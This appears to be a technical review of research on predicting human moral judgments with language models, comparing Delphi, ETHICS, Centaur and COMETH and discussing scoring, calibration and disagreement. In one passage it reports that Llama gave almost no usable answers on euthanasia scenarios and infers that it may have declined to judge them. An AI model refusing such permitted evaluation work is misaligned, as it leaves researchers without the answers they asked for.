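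Talat and colleagues compare averaging moral judgments with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the actual weight, but there is no comparable way to check an average moral opinion. In some parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could reproduce those views. Talat and colleagues also worry that automated verdicts shut down the debate through which societies change their norms. Nobody can argue with the model, and none of the crowd workers is responsible for its verdict on a new case.

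Some of their points concern the data, in which a phrase such as "stealing money if you are bored" leaves out most of what a person would want to know before judging. Some of Delphi's answers are also not about morality. For example, Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which is true as health advice.

Jiang and colleagues reply that one can report common moral beliefs without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has published the dominant moral views of many countries since 1981 without its researchers telling anyone to adopt them. The team says it does not argue that people should follow Delphi's output. Talat and colleagues had also objected that conflicting judgments cannot produce a coherent ethics. The Delphi team replies that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise both intuitions and principles until they fit together, a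 method known as reflective equilibrium. The team concedes that its model doesn't resolve conflicts this way.

The comparison with the World Values Survey works for the prediction task but not for how Delphi presented its answers. The survey reports results by country or region, whereas Delphi's public demo, which received more than four million queries, returned "it's rude" without indicating who thought so or how many disagreed. "Most US crowd workers would call this rude" would have been a descriptive answer. Once someone uses the predictions to block an act or reward an AI system, calling them descriptive no longer settles who is responsible for a bad verdict.

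*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) gives some evidence about whose morality Delphi learned. It adapted standard psychological questionnaires so that Delphi could answer them. Delphi's answers gave most weight to personal autonomy, care and fairness, which is roughly what one would expect from young, liberal Americans. It agreed with every statement that all people's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good. These answers may well match the views of the people who supplied the ratings, but they would be poor predictions of people's moral judgments in many other places.

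### ETHICS and its harder test set

Hendrycks and colleagues published the ETHICS benchmark in 2020 to test whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgments. It has five parts, on justice, duties, virtues, utility and commonsense morality, each with two test sets. The second set was adversarially filtered to remove questions that models can answer too easily, often because of some pattern in the wording. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large model scored 90.4% on the ordinary commonsense set but only 63.4% on the filtered one, where guessing would give about 50%. Much of the ordinary score apparently came from patterns that the filter removed.

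Part of this gap comes from the filter, which favours questions that were difficult for models of that period. A later model with different weaknesses should have a smaller gap. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi on 100 examples from each part, and it scored 81.0% on the ordinary commonsense set and 69.0% on the filtered one. T5 without the Norm Bank training scored 69.9% and 55.4%. The short scenarios from the commonsense part were already in the Norm Bank, so Delphi's commonsense scores do not measure transfer alone.

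The justice questions were new to Delphi, and they test context more directly. They come in groups of four scenarios that differ only by small edits, and a model gets credit only if it judges all four correctly. This makes it much harder to succeed by judging the act alone. Delphi judged all four correctly in 55.6% of the ordinary groups and 43.3% of the filtered ones. If its errors on the four scenarios were independent, it would be right on about 86% and 81% of single scenarios, since $0.86^4 \approx 0.55$ and $0.81^4 \approx 0.43$.

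Language models have improved enormously since 2020, so these scores do not show the limits of current models. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model could do COMETH's task, because ETHICS by design excludes divisive subjects such as euthanasia, which is the subject of 50 COMETH scenarios.

### Centaur

In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur to predict human behaviour more generally than Delphi, which learned from moral judgments. They made it by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychological experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text, including the instructions, what a participant saw and what they chose. During training they penalised only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so the model did not have to learn to reproduce the instructions.

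They kept the cost down by leaving Llama's parameters unchanged and training small additions to them. The fine-tuned model replaces a large table of numbers, $W$, with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller tables. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, then $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.2% of the 67 million in $W$. A research group without a large computing budget can afford training on this scale.

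The researchers also tested Centaur on tasks outside its training experiments, including moral decision-making. They report that it captured people's behaviour across these tasks, while smaller models and models without the fine-tuning did not do so consistently. This suggests that a moral predictor might benefit from training on data unrelated to morality. But choosing between options in an experiment is different from blaming or supporting someone else's act. In many of the experiments, Centaur could also use the same participant's earlier choices, which don't exist for a survey panel that has not yet seen a scenario. Later tests used reworded instructions to check whether Centaur responds to the content of a task or mostly to patterns in the choices.

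### Correcting a wrong verdict

When COMETH gets a scenario wrong, a researcher can look for a bad feature mark or a badly formed context. A fine-tuned model has nothing comparable to inspect, so the usual remedy is more training. For an improved version called Delphi+, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries from Delphi's public demo, many of them about gender, race or other identities. At least three people checked each of Delphi's answers and corrected the wrong ones. The researchers used about 200,000 new question-and-answer pairs to train Delphi+, then tested both versions on about 8,000 statements that some group has a human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with only 1.3% of the statements, and Delphi+'s with 0.7%. Delphi+'s accuracy on the Norm Bank's three labels was 80.2%, almost the same as Delphi's.

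The team also tried adding explicit rules. Their Delphi-Hybrid system handles a query as follows.

1. It splits the act into parts and rephrases it. "Shooting a bear to save your child", for instance, has the parts "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It collects Delphi's verdicts on the original, the rephrased versions and the parts. It also applies rules based on Bernard Gert's common morality, the source of MoralChoice's ten rules, with another model supplying likely motives and consequences.
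3. It marks which of these verdicts contradict each other.
4. It looks for the set that keeps as many verdicts as possible with as few contradictions as possible, counting Delphi's verdicts on the whole act three times as much as the others. The majority in that set decides.

A researcher can see which verdicts conflicted and change a rule directly, so this system has some of the transparency of a modular pipeline. It was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the demo, but 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank examples. If all errors count equally, the rules would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 35% of queries were difficult (2.0 / 5.7). The case for the rules is stronger if serious errors, such as approving of genocide, count for more than minor ones.

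## Scoring predictions against held-out majority judgments

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH predicts the majority label for about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for language models that they prompted directly. The COMETH figure matches their detailed results, which average 59%. The 30% figure depends on how one counts unusable answers, and the one model that always gave a usable answer scored about 45%.

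The 59% comes from nine runs over all 300 scenarios, in which three language models each extracted features under three prompts. For direct prompting, the researchers gave the models the scenarios with five prompts. Three asked only for "Support", "Blame" or "Neutral", and two also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

### Six core actions with very different rates

The scores behind this average differ widely between core actions. The last column of this table gives the share of majority labels that COMETH matches when a scenario's context is already known from the ratings.

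| Core action | COMETH, worst to best run | COMETH, mean | Context known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 82–94% | 89% | 94% |
| Stealing | 76–90% | 83% | 86% |
| Euthanasia | 62–78% | 69% | 90% |
| Illegal protest | 34–56% | 47% | 98% |
| Lying to support someone | 20–50% | 34% | 78% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 22–38% | 31% | 92% |
| All six | 55–63% | 59% | 90% |

None of the six means is within ten points of the headline 59%, so that figure is a poor guide to how COMETH would do on any particular kind of act. Morlat and colleagues report a rate for theft that is 14 points above the rate for euthanasia, although they write that COMETH does better on unambiguous actions, such as euthanasia and killing to protect, than on contested ones, such as protest and theft.

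COMETH mispredicts about 41% of the labels. Roughly 10 points of that error remain even when the context is known, and the other 31 come from having to guess the context from the text. This split is approximate because a wrong context can still give the right label. Guessing the context lowers accuracy by only 3 to 5 points for killing and theft, but by 51 points for illegal protest and 61 for self-interested lies. Better contexts would therefore not help much with protest and lies unless the features also improved. The text of the protest scenarios does seem to contain the needed information, since the researchers' hand-made features predicted 94% of those labels.

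### Where the 30% comes from

The published rates for direct prompting average 44%, not 30%, over three models, five prompts and six core actions. A separate table gives error rates, which average 14%, and 44 minus 14 is 30.

The likely explanation is that the 44% counts unusable answers as matches and the headline figure removes them. This is an inference from the published numbers, since the paper does not describe the calculation. The clearest evidence is Llama's result on euthanasia with one of the confidence prompts, where the error rate and the alignment rate were both 100%. The alignment rate is at least as high as the error rate in all 90 combinations of model, prompt and core action. In 11 of them, the two rates add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if unusable answers counted as misses.

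The researchers do not seem to have excluded the unusable answers either. With another prompt, 94% of Llama's 50 answers on euthanasia were errors, which leaves 3 usable answers. The alignment rate for three answers can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, but the published rate is 94%.

An "error" might also have been an answer in the wrong format whose verdict the researchers could still read. Llama could then have matched all 50 euthanasia labels with badly formatted answers. This seems less likely, because it would not explain why Llama's error rate and alignment rate are exactly equal in four combinations, or where the 30% came from. Some alignment rates, such as 27%, are still unexplained because they are impossible with 50 single answers, so the scoring may also have involved repeated runs or partial credit.

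The next table shows how much the treatment of unusable answers matters. Its last two columns are recalculated from the published rates, assuming the inference is right.

| Model | Published rate | Unusable answers | Rate if unusable answers are misses | Rate among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 36% | 8% | 28% | 31% |
| Llama | 51% | 35% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen | 45% | 0% | 45% | 45% |
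| All three | 44% | 14% | 30% | 35% |

When unusable answers are no longer counted as matches, Llama falls from the best of the three models to the worst, and the ranking of its prompts also changes. The prompt with the highest published rate, 64%, produced 55% unusable answers, which leaves about 9% real matches. Morlat and colleagues cite Llama's range of 41% to 64% as evidence that directly prompted models are sensitive to wording. Most of that range seems to reflect how often Llama failed to give a usable answer, rather than changes in its verdicts.

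These failures probably have causes besides bad formatting. With the simplest prompt, Llama gave a usable answer to every scenario about theft or a self-interested lie, but to only 6% of those about euthanasia. It may have declined to judge euthanasia, or discussed it without choosing a label. Asking for a confidence score raised the share of unusable answers from 20–26% to 49–55% for Llama and from 1% to 18–19% for Mistral.

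An unusable answer should count as a miss when the model is meant to be used as a filter, but it is closer to missing data when the aim is to study the model's moral judgments. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) left such answers out of the score, and *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) also coded them as missing. The most informative practice is to report the share of valid answers separately, as *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) does. In that study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave valid answers more than 99% of the time, so the problem may be small for stronger models. Researchers can also prevent unusable answers with constrained decoding, which allows the model to produce only the permitted labels.

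### The same model inside and outside COMETH

Qwen allows the fairest comparison because it had no unusable answers. It averaged 59% inside COMETH and 45% when prompted directly, so COMETH's lead was about 15 points, half the headline figure.

| Core action | Qwen inside COMETH | Qwen prompted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 67% | 15% |
| Stealing | 79% | 34% |
| Killing to protect | 91% | 54% |
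| Illegal protest | 54% | 62% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 31% | 44% |
| Lying to support someone | 35% | 59% |

COMETH did better on three core actions and direct prompting did better on the other three. Euthanasia accounts for more than half of COMETH's overall lead. Without it, COMETH would average 58% and direct prompting 51%.

Qwen's direct score on euthanasia is strangely low, since random guessing would get about 33%. To score so far below chance, a model has to make consistent errors. Qwen may have answered "neutral" or "blame" to many scenarios that most raters supported, although the paper does not list its answers. If so, a few rated examples would easily correct the problem. Qwen would have applied a stricter threshold than the raters, but may still have predicted which cases of euthanasia people find more acceptable.

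The results for lies suggest that COMETH's yes-or-no features omit information that Qwen can use when it reads the whole text. A combined system that used direct prompting for lies and protest, and COMETH for the rest, would score about 67% based on the rates in the table. That figure is biased upward because it relies on choosing the better method for each action after seeing the results. A fair test would make the choice using only the training scenarios.

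### Rules that never read the circumstances

Direct prompting scored 30%, no better than random guessing among the three labels, and COMETH did no better than guessing on the two kinds of lie, where it scored 31% and 34%.

A more demanding baseline gives every scenario the most common label for its core action. COMETH could easily do this because it sorts scenarios by core action and has ratings for the training scenarios. This baseline ignores the circumstances, so a system meant to learn from context should beat it. Morlat and colleagues do not report the baseline's score, but their other results set a minimum for it on three of the core actions.

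If 50 scenarios are divided among three labels, the most common label must cover at least 17 of them, or 34%. COMETH's mean is 31.1% for self-interested lies and 33.8% for supportive ones, so always giving the most common label would do at least slightly better on both.

For illegal protest, the K-means comparison gives a higher minimum score for a rule that always predicts the most common label. Two K-means groups matched 48 of the 50 majority labels (96%). Two groups can give only two different labels, so one of those labels must be correct for at least 24 scenarios, or 48%. COMETH's mean is 47%. For half of the core actions, then, an average COMETH run does no better than this rule, which ignores the circumstances. The rule would have a small disadvantage in practice, because it would have to find the most common label from the training scenarios and could pick the wrong one if two labels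 were nearly tied.

COMETH may also do only slightly better on theft than always giving the most common label. With hand-made features, about two thirds of the thefts it placed in the wrong context still got the right label. If these wrong placements were random and only two labels mattered, each would give the right label with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of thefts with the more common label. This probability is 0.68 when $p$ is about 0.80, so always giving that label would score about 80%, compared with COMETH's 83%. But the placements were probably not random, since contexts with similar features may also have similar judgments, so $p$ could be much lower. Counting the majority labels would give the true share.

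Some studies correct for chance with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e$ at one third, Qwen's kappa is about 0.39 inside COMETH and 0.17 when prompted directly.

Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is estimated. Machidon and colleagues tested three leading models on 500 questions with two possible answers each, and report agreement of up to 0.889 and a kappa of up to 0.857. These figures imply a chance agreement of only 22%, although chance is usually near 50% for questions with two answers. This is probably because they pooled five types of question with different labels, which makes accidental matches look rarer than they are. With chance at 50%, the kappa would be about 0.78. Their kappa for agreement among the human annotators implies a chance level of 51%, so the human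 and model kappas are not comparable.

### Giving the prompted model the same ratings

In each round of cross-validation, COMETH learns from 48 rated scenarios about the same core action, while the directly prompted models see no ratings. COMETH's lead therefore reflects both its method and its access to this data, and the published comparison can't separate the two.

A fairer baseline would put the same 48 scenarios and their majority labels into the prompt. Many of the scenarios are only a sentence long, so they would fit easily. Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much examples can help. In *ProMoral-Bench*, they compared ten kinds of prompt, some with five labelled examples, on four models. Their data included the Reddit stories from Scruples, which have five possible labels.

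The effect of adding examples to the prompt varied a lot between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49% with the best prompt that had no examples, and 60% with examples and a short explanation before each answer. With examples, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 63% to 66%, GPT-4.1 fell from 60% to 57%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed at 59%.

Thomas and colleagues warn that their examples came from the same dataset as the test questions, so a gain is not evidence that the models would do better on other kinds of material. This matters less for a comparison with COMETH, which also learns from scenarios in the same collection as the test cases, because examples from it would give both methods the same advantage.

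Another baseline that takes little compute would be a standard classifier trained directly on the scenarios' embeddings. The three classifiers that Morlat and colleagues tested had to identify contexts from features, so their results do not show how well this baseline would work.

### What 50 scenarios can establish

The error bars in the paper's main chart show the standard deviation between prompts. They indicate how much the scores vary with the prompt's wording, but not how much a score might have changed if the researchers had written 50 other scenarios about the same core action.

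For a score near 50% on 50 scenarios, the usual 95% interval for that second kind of uncertainty extends about 14 points each way. This interval works badly for scores near 0% or 100%. Mistral's best run on killing to protect scored 94% (47 of 50), which gives an interval from 87% to an impossible 101%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are usually much too narrow on small, specialised tests, and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred items.

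The Wilson interval is a common alternative that can't go above 100%. For a score $p$ on $n$ scenarios, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For Mistral's 94% this gives 84% to 98%.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison between the two ways of using Qwen. The standard errors here are rough, because they treat the two sets of answers as independent and use averages over several prompts. COMETH's overall lead of 15 points is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be an accident of which scenarios the researchers wrote. Its leads on euthanasia, theft and killing are even clearer. Direct prompting leads by about 2.5 standard errors on supportive lies, which is fairly good evidence that it is better there, but by only about 1.4 on self-interested lies. The difference on illegal protest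 is 8 points, or four scenarios. This is less than one standard error, so it is unclear which method is better there.

Both methods judged the same scenarios, so a paired test could compare them. McNemar's test, which Thomas and colleagues used to compare prompts, uses only the scenarios that one method got right and the other got wrong. It can often detect a difference that separate intervals would miss, but it requires each method's answer to each scenario.

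None of these calculations covers errors in the majority labels themselves, which set the noise ceiling.

### Whether the held-out scenarios were really held out

Cross-validation is a proper test only if the held-out scenarios play no part in building the predictor. Morlat and colleagues describe creating the contexts and features first, then starting cross-validation when the module learns its weights. If they followed this order, the ratings of the two held-out scenarios had already helped to form the contexts, and the language model chose the features after reading both scenarios' texts, sorted by how people judged them.

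This kind of error is called leakage, and narrow features could make it worse. For example, one of the features for theft is "login credentials". If the language model proposed it because a single scenario in some context involves stolen login details, the feature would identify that scenario's context almost perfectly. Whether the module can use this when the scenario is held out depends on how it calculates the context profiles.

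If the profiles count all 50 scenarios, the feature might have a frequency of 10% in its own context and, after a small correction to avoid zeros, 0.1% in the others. The difference in log-likelihood would be $\ln(0.10/0.001) \approx 4.6$ before weighting, which is large compared with the gap of 2.7 between the highest and lowest scores for the farmer who shot a stranger. If the profiles count only the 48 training scenarios, the feature is equally rare in every context and doesn't help to distinguish them. The paper doesn't specify which scenarios the profiles count. Some leakage would remain even in the second case, because the language model chose the broader features, such as "urgent need", with the held-out scenarios already sorted into their contexts.

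It is hard to tell how much this leakage raised the scores. It did not guarantee success, since COMETH did no better than chance on lies with the same procedure. But theft, for which several features seem to fit only one or two scenarios, has one of the highest scores. Other parts of the method were more careful. The researchers tuned COMETH's two thresholds on artificial data, and their headline figure is an average over all the prompts rather than the best prompt's result.

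A cleaner test would set aside the two held-out scenarios before anything else. COMETH would form contexts from the other 48, propose features for those contexts and learn the weights before processing the held-out pair. Scoring would require only the pair's majority labels, not their contexts. With 25 rounds for each of six core actions, the language model would propose features 150 times for each prompt instead of six. That would still take little compute with models of this size. The researchers could also hold out ten scenarios at a time, which would reduce the number to 30.

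### Stronger models

Morlat and colleagues tested direct prompting only on fairly small models. Even the largest, Qwen, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. The paper's October 2026 revision still has no result for a frontier model. The researchers used GPT-4 for other steps but do not report its verdicts on the scenarios. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a score for a stronger model on these 300 scenarios.

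Results on other collections suggest that such a model would beat Qwen's 45%, but they don't show by how much. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched 88 to 89% of the majority labels, each based on three annotators. Their questions came from the ETHICS benchmark and had two possible answers, which makes them much easier than COMETH's. More parameters improved Google's Gemma, from 79% at 12 billion to 86% at 27 billion, but not GaMS, a Slovene model family based on Gemma, which stayed at 80%.

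The type of question seems to affect scores more than the choice among strong models. With their best prompts, the four models that Thomas and colleagues tested scored 92 to 96% on short, two-answer ETHICS questions, but only 59 to 66% on Scruples. COMETH's scenarios are short, like those in ETHICS, but they have three labels and come from dilemmas written to be ambiguous. A frontier model could plausibly score anywhere between those two ranges on COMETH, or lower if it uses "neutral" differently from the raters.

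The test would take only 300 short prompts, or 600 with a second version that includes rated examples. But the scenarios are in a public repository, so the training data of models trained after their release may include them. The existing baseline doesn't have this problem, because the three models in the paper came out before the scenarios were released.

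## Predicting how far people disagree

Suppose 40% of people support an act, 30% are neutral and 30% blame it, while a second act splits the same people 95%, 3% and 2%. Both scenarios get the label "support", so a system that predicts "support" for both has a perfect alignment rate. But a filter that allowed both acts would treat them the same, even though 30% of people blame the first and only 2% blame the second.

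### Two scores for a predicted distribution

For tasks like this, Lourie and colleagues recommend total variation distance or cross-entropy instead of scores based on single labels. If $p_k$ is the share of raters who gave answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the predicted share, the total variation distance is

$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If a system predicts a 95/3/2 split for a scenario where people split 40/30/30, the distance is ½ × (0.55 + 0.27 + 0.28) = 0.55. Predicting 40/30/30 when people split 95/3/2 gives the same distance.

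Cross-entropy, or the log score, is

$$L(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k,$$

and lower is better. For the two example splits it gives:

| Raters' split | Predicted 40/30/30 | Predicted 95/3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40/30/30 | 1.09 | 2.25 |
| 95/3/2 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

Even a perfect prediction scores 1.09 on the divided scenario, so to compare log scores between scenarios we must first subtract each scenario's best possible score. The result is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which COMETH uses for grouping. It is 1.16 for false confidence and 0.70 for false doubt, whereas total variation distance is the same for both mistakes. A prediction of 100/0/0 gets an infinite log score if even one rater disagrees.

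Total variation distance is easier to interpret, but it can reward overconfidence when there are few raters. If only one person judged the 40/30/30 scenario, the correct prediction would be 0.66 away from that person's vote on average, while a prediction of 100/0/0 would be only 0.60 away. The log score favours the correct prediction however small the panel is. This problem is much smaller with 17 raters, though sampling error alone would still put a perfect prediction about 0.14 away from the panel's shares.

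### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. This definition is misleading when "right" means matching the most common label. Suppose people split 40/30/30 between "support" and two other labels, and a system predicts this split correctly. Its confidence in "support" is 40%, but "support" is the most common label in every such case, so the system looks badly underconfident.

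*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. The usual calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. It was 0.25 for a hypothetical system whose predictions exactly matched the share of people choosing each answer, but only 0.14 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. A standard correction that makes all predictions less confident reduced the ordinary model's error to 0.03. But the average total variation distance between its predictions and the human shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22, so the correction made the model well calibrated without making it much better at predicting where people disagree.

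Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted shares with the human shares for each item instead. Averages over many items can hide large errors. A system that predicted 67.5/16.5/16 for both example scenarios would be right on average but 0.275 away from the raters' shares on each.

### How closely language models match the spread

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test on moral questions. It uses the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which the researchers built from the same Reddit forum as Scruples. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, or 32 per dilemma. The researchers kept only verdicts that the poster was or was not in the wrong, and coded them as unacceptable or acceptable. To stop models from reciting memorised verdicts or siding with the narrator, they also had GPT-4o-mini retell each story, and discarded any retelling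 that the model still recognised as coming from the forum.

The researchers asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, with some randomness in its answers. They then measured the gap between the models' and people's shares of "acceptable" verdicts, which equals the total variation distance when there are two labels. The gap averaged about 25 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 22 for a pool of several companies' models. The models matched people well when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap was about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the pool, because the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

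A rule that predicted an even split for every dilemma would also have an average gap of about 25 points, because the dilemmas are spread almost evenly over levels of agreement from 50% to 100%. This calculation is not in the paper. The models did much better than that rule on clear cases and much worse on divided ones.

The models in this test are now old, but *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in a comparison of 25 models. Where people were most divided, many of the models had gaps close to 50 points, the maximum possible.

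The models may still have been able to predict the disagreement. The basic prompt told the model to act as an impartial evaluator and give its own verdict, not to estimate what share of people would find the act acceptable. A person who gave the same verdict 32 times might still know that others disagree. Repeated sampling is a reasonable way to test a deployed adviser, since each user gets one answer, but to test a predictor, researchers should ask it to estimate the shares.

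Training a model to reason at length before it answers may not help either. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers were worse at predicting disagreement when people's answers varied a lot. Making them reason for longer did not improve their predictions. A likely reason is that such training rewards finding one correct answer.

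### The values behind the verdicts

Russo and colleagues also extracted the values that people and models mentioned in their explanations, and sorted them into 60 types. Nine of the ten most common types were the same for people and models. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Values such as inclusivity, communication and child welfare were more common in people's explanations.

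Their remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, makes the model judge each dilemma from many points of view. The researchers count how often people invoke each value in dilemmas on a given topic. For each verdict, they use those frequencies to draw a random set of weighted values, then prompt the model to judge by that set alone. One verdict might rest mainly on honesty and another on family, so verdicts on the same dilemma can differ.

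The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 for the most divided dilemmas. The 8-point result somewhat overstates the improvement, because it comes from the best of five settings the researchers tried for how far a topic's values may depart from the overall frequencies. The other four gave gaps of 12 to 18 points on the same dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas from the forum, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, which is a better estimate of the improvement and still a large one.

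The 5-point gap is surprisingly small. Even if a model's underlying probability exactly equalled the human share, 32 random verdicts per dilemma would miss that share by about 7 points on average when people are evenly divided. The researchers may have averaged several runs before calculating the gap, but the paper does not say so.

They also tested a version that merges several points of view into one answer. Readers rated these answers as reflecting more perspectives, but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons.

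### Training on the shares

Another approach, soft-label training, trains the model to predict the share of raters who chose each answer. For the 40/30/30 scenario, the target is 40/30/30. Ordinary, hard-label training sets the target to 100/0/0 and penalises the model for any probability it gives to "neutral" or "blame". Both methods use the log score as the penalty, but with soft labels it is lowest when the prediction equals the raters' shares.

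Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two methods on three collections, none about morality. They trained a small network on fixed embeddings and repeated each comparison ten times.

| Collection | Raters per item | Divergence, hard → soft | Reduction | Accuracy, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous images | 50 | 0.596 → 0.406 | 32% | 78.5% → 78.1% |
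| Sentence pairs | 100 | 0.367 → 0.319 | 13% | 51.8% → 55.3% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 → 0.361 | 16% | 52.0% → 52.0% |

The paper reports an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but that is the figure for the images alone, and the three reductions average about 20%. Accuracy on the majority label improved clearly for the sentence pairs and hardly changed for the others. The soft-label models' uncertainty about each item also matched people's uncertainty more closely, although for the sentence pairs the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.28.

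The politeness result is the most encouraging for moral judgments, because politeness is also a social judgment and the panels were even smaller than COMETH's. Soft labels require no extra ratings if the researchers have kept the individual answers. Researchers could easily train the same kind of network on COMETH's 300 scenarios, though the politeness collection is more than ten times as large.

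### Models of individual raters

A distribution of answers shows how many people blame an act but not who they are. If the same people tend to be strict about every theft, a system can learn this and predict each person's answer.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) did this for 23 annotators who had labelled about 35,000 tweets. The labels record whether a tweet expresses one of five "moral foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), and whether it expresses the virtue or the corresponding vice. They are not judgments of anyone's conduct.

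The simpler of the two models uses the language model BERT to compute a score for each label from the text, then adds a fixed correction for each annotator. To apply this to blame and support, suppose the text alone gives 40% support, 30% neutral and 30% blame, and a strict annotator has a correction of +1 for blame. The softmax multiplies the blame share by $e \approx 2.72$ and rescales, which gives about 26% support, 20% neutral and 54% blame. This changes the predicted answer for this annotator from support to blame. The second model gives each annotator a separate set of weights on the text's features, so it can represent someone who is strict about some subjects and lenient about others.

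The average macro F1 on individual labels was 62.6 without any annotator information, 66.8 with the fixed corrections and 72.8 with separate weights. The gain from the fixed corrections may mostly reflect labelling habits, since corrections based only on how often each annotator used each label worked about as well. The further gain from separate weights is better evidence that annotators read the tweets differently.

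But when the researchers averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to get a single label per tweet, the model with separate weights did worse than ordinary BERT. It had to predict how annotators would label kinds of tweets those annotators had never seen, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. COMETH's survey has the same problem, because its six groups of participants judged separate sets of scenarios.

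An experiment with actual moral judgments also found stable differences between people. In *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* (Andrejević, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2020), 313 people saw how much of $10 one person had given to another. They rated the offer from bad to good, then learned how much the recipient had earlier given to someone else, and rated the offer again.

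Before learning the context, most people rated generous offers as good and low ones as bad, but about 16% also rated an even split as clearly good. After learning it, most people judged offers by comparing them with how generous the recipient had been earlier. About a third (32%) then considered an offer that matched the recipient's earlier one better than a higher offer, apparently because they valued giving people what they had given others. Ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other in 22% of trials.

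People kept to these patterns throughout the session, which would be unlikely if they were answering at random. Those who most favoured generosity before learning the context also tended to favour relative generosity afterwards (a correlation of 0.46). Some people rated low offers mildly at first, then condemned them strongly once they knew that the recipient had been generous. They were probably waiting for more information when they gave their first ratings, which is one possible meaning of a neutral answer in COMETH's survey. The same fact can change two people's judgments in different ways, so a predictor needs to learn more than whether a person is strict.

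### Abstaining when opinion is divided

A system that predicts the share of people who give each answer can decline to give a verdict when no answer has enough support. Suppose the penalty is 1 for contradicting a randomly chosen person and 0.2 for referring the case to a human. The system should answer only if the predicted share of the leading answer is at least 80%. It would answer the 95/3/2 scenario and refer the 40/30/30 one to a human.

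The system also needs to distinguish disagreement among people from uncertainty in its own predictions. Lourie and colleagues point out that a prediction of 50% can mean either that half of all people hold a view, or that everyone agrees but the system can't determine which view they hold. They have the system predict a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each answer. The expected shares are $\alpha_k/\sum_j\alpha_j$, and a larger total means more certainty about those shares. The numbers 4, 3, 3 and 40, 30, 30 both give an expected split of 40/30/30, but the typical error in the 40% estimate is about 15 points in the first case and 5 in the second. More ratings of similar scenarios would help in the first case, while in the second the system could report that people are divided.

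Language models rarely abstain unless they are trained to. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) let nine models choose one of two patients or flip a coin. The models chose the coin much less often than people did, and rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best model's accuracy on the three options rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a simple neural network trained only on those decisions. The fine-tuned models did flip coins, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. These errors are partly due to the test, which scored each case against one person's answer without identifying that person to the models, so their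 predictions could not reflect how decisive that person was. It would be fairer to compare the models' rate of coin flips with the share of people who flipped.

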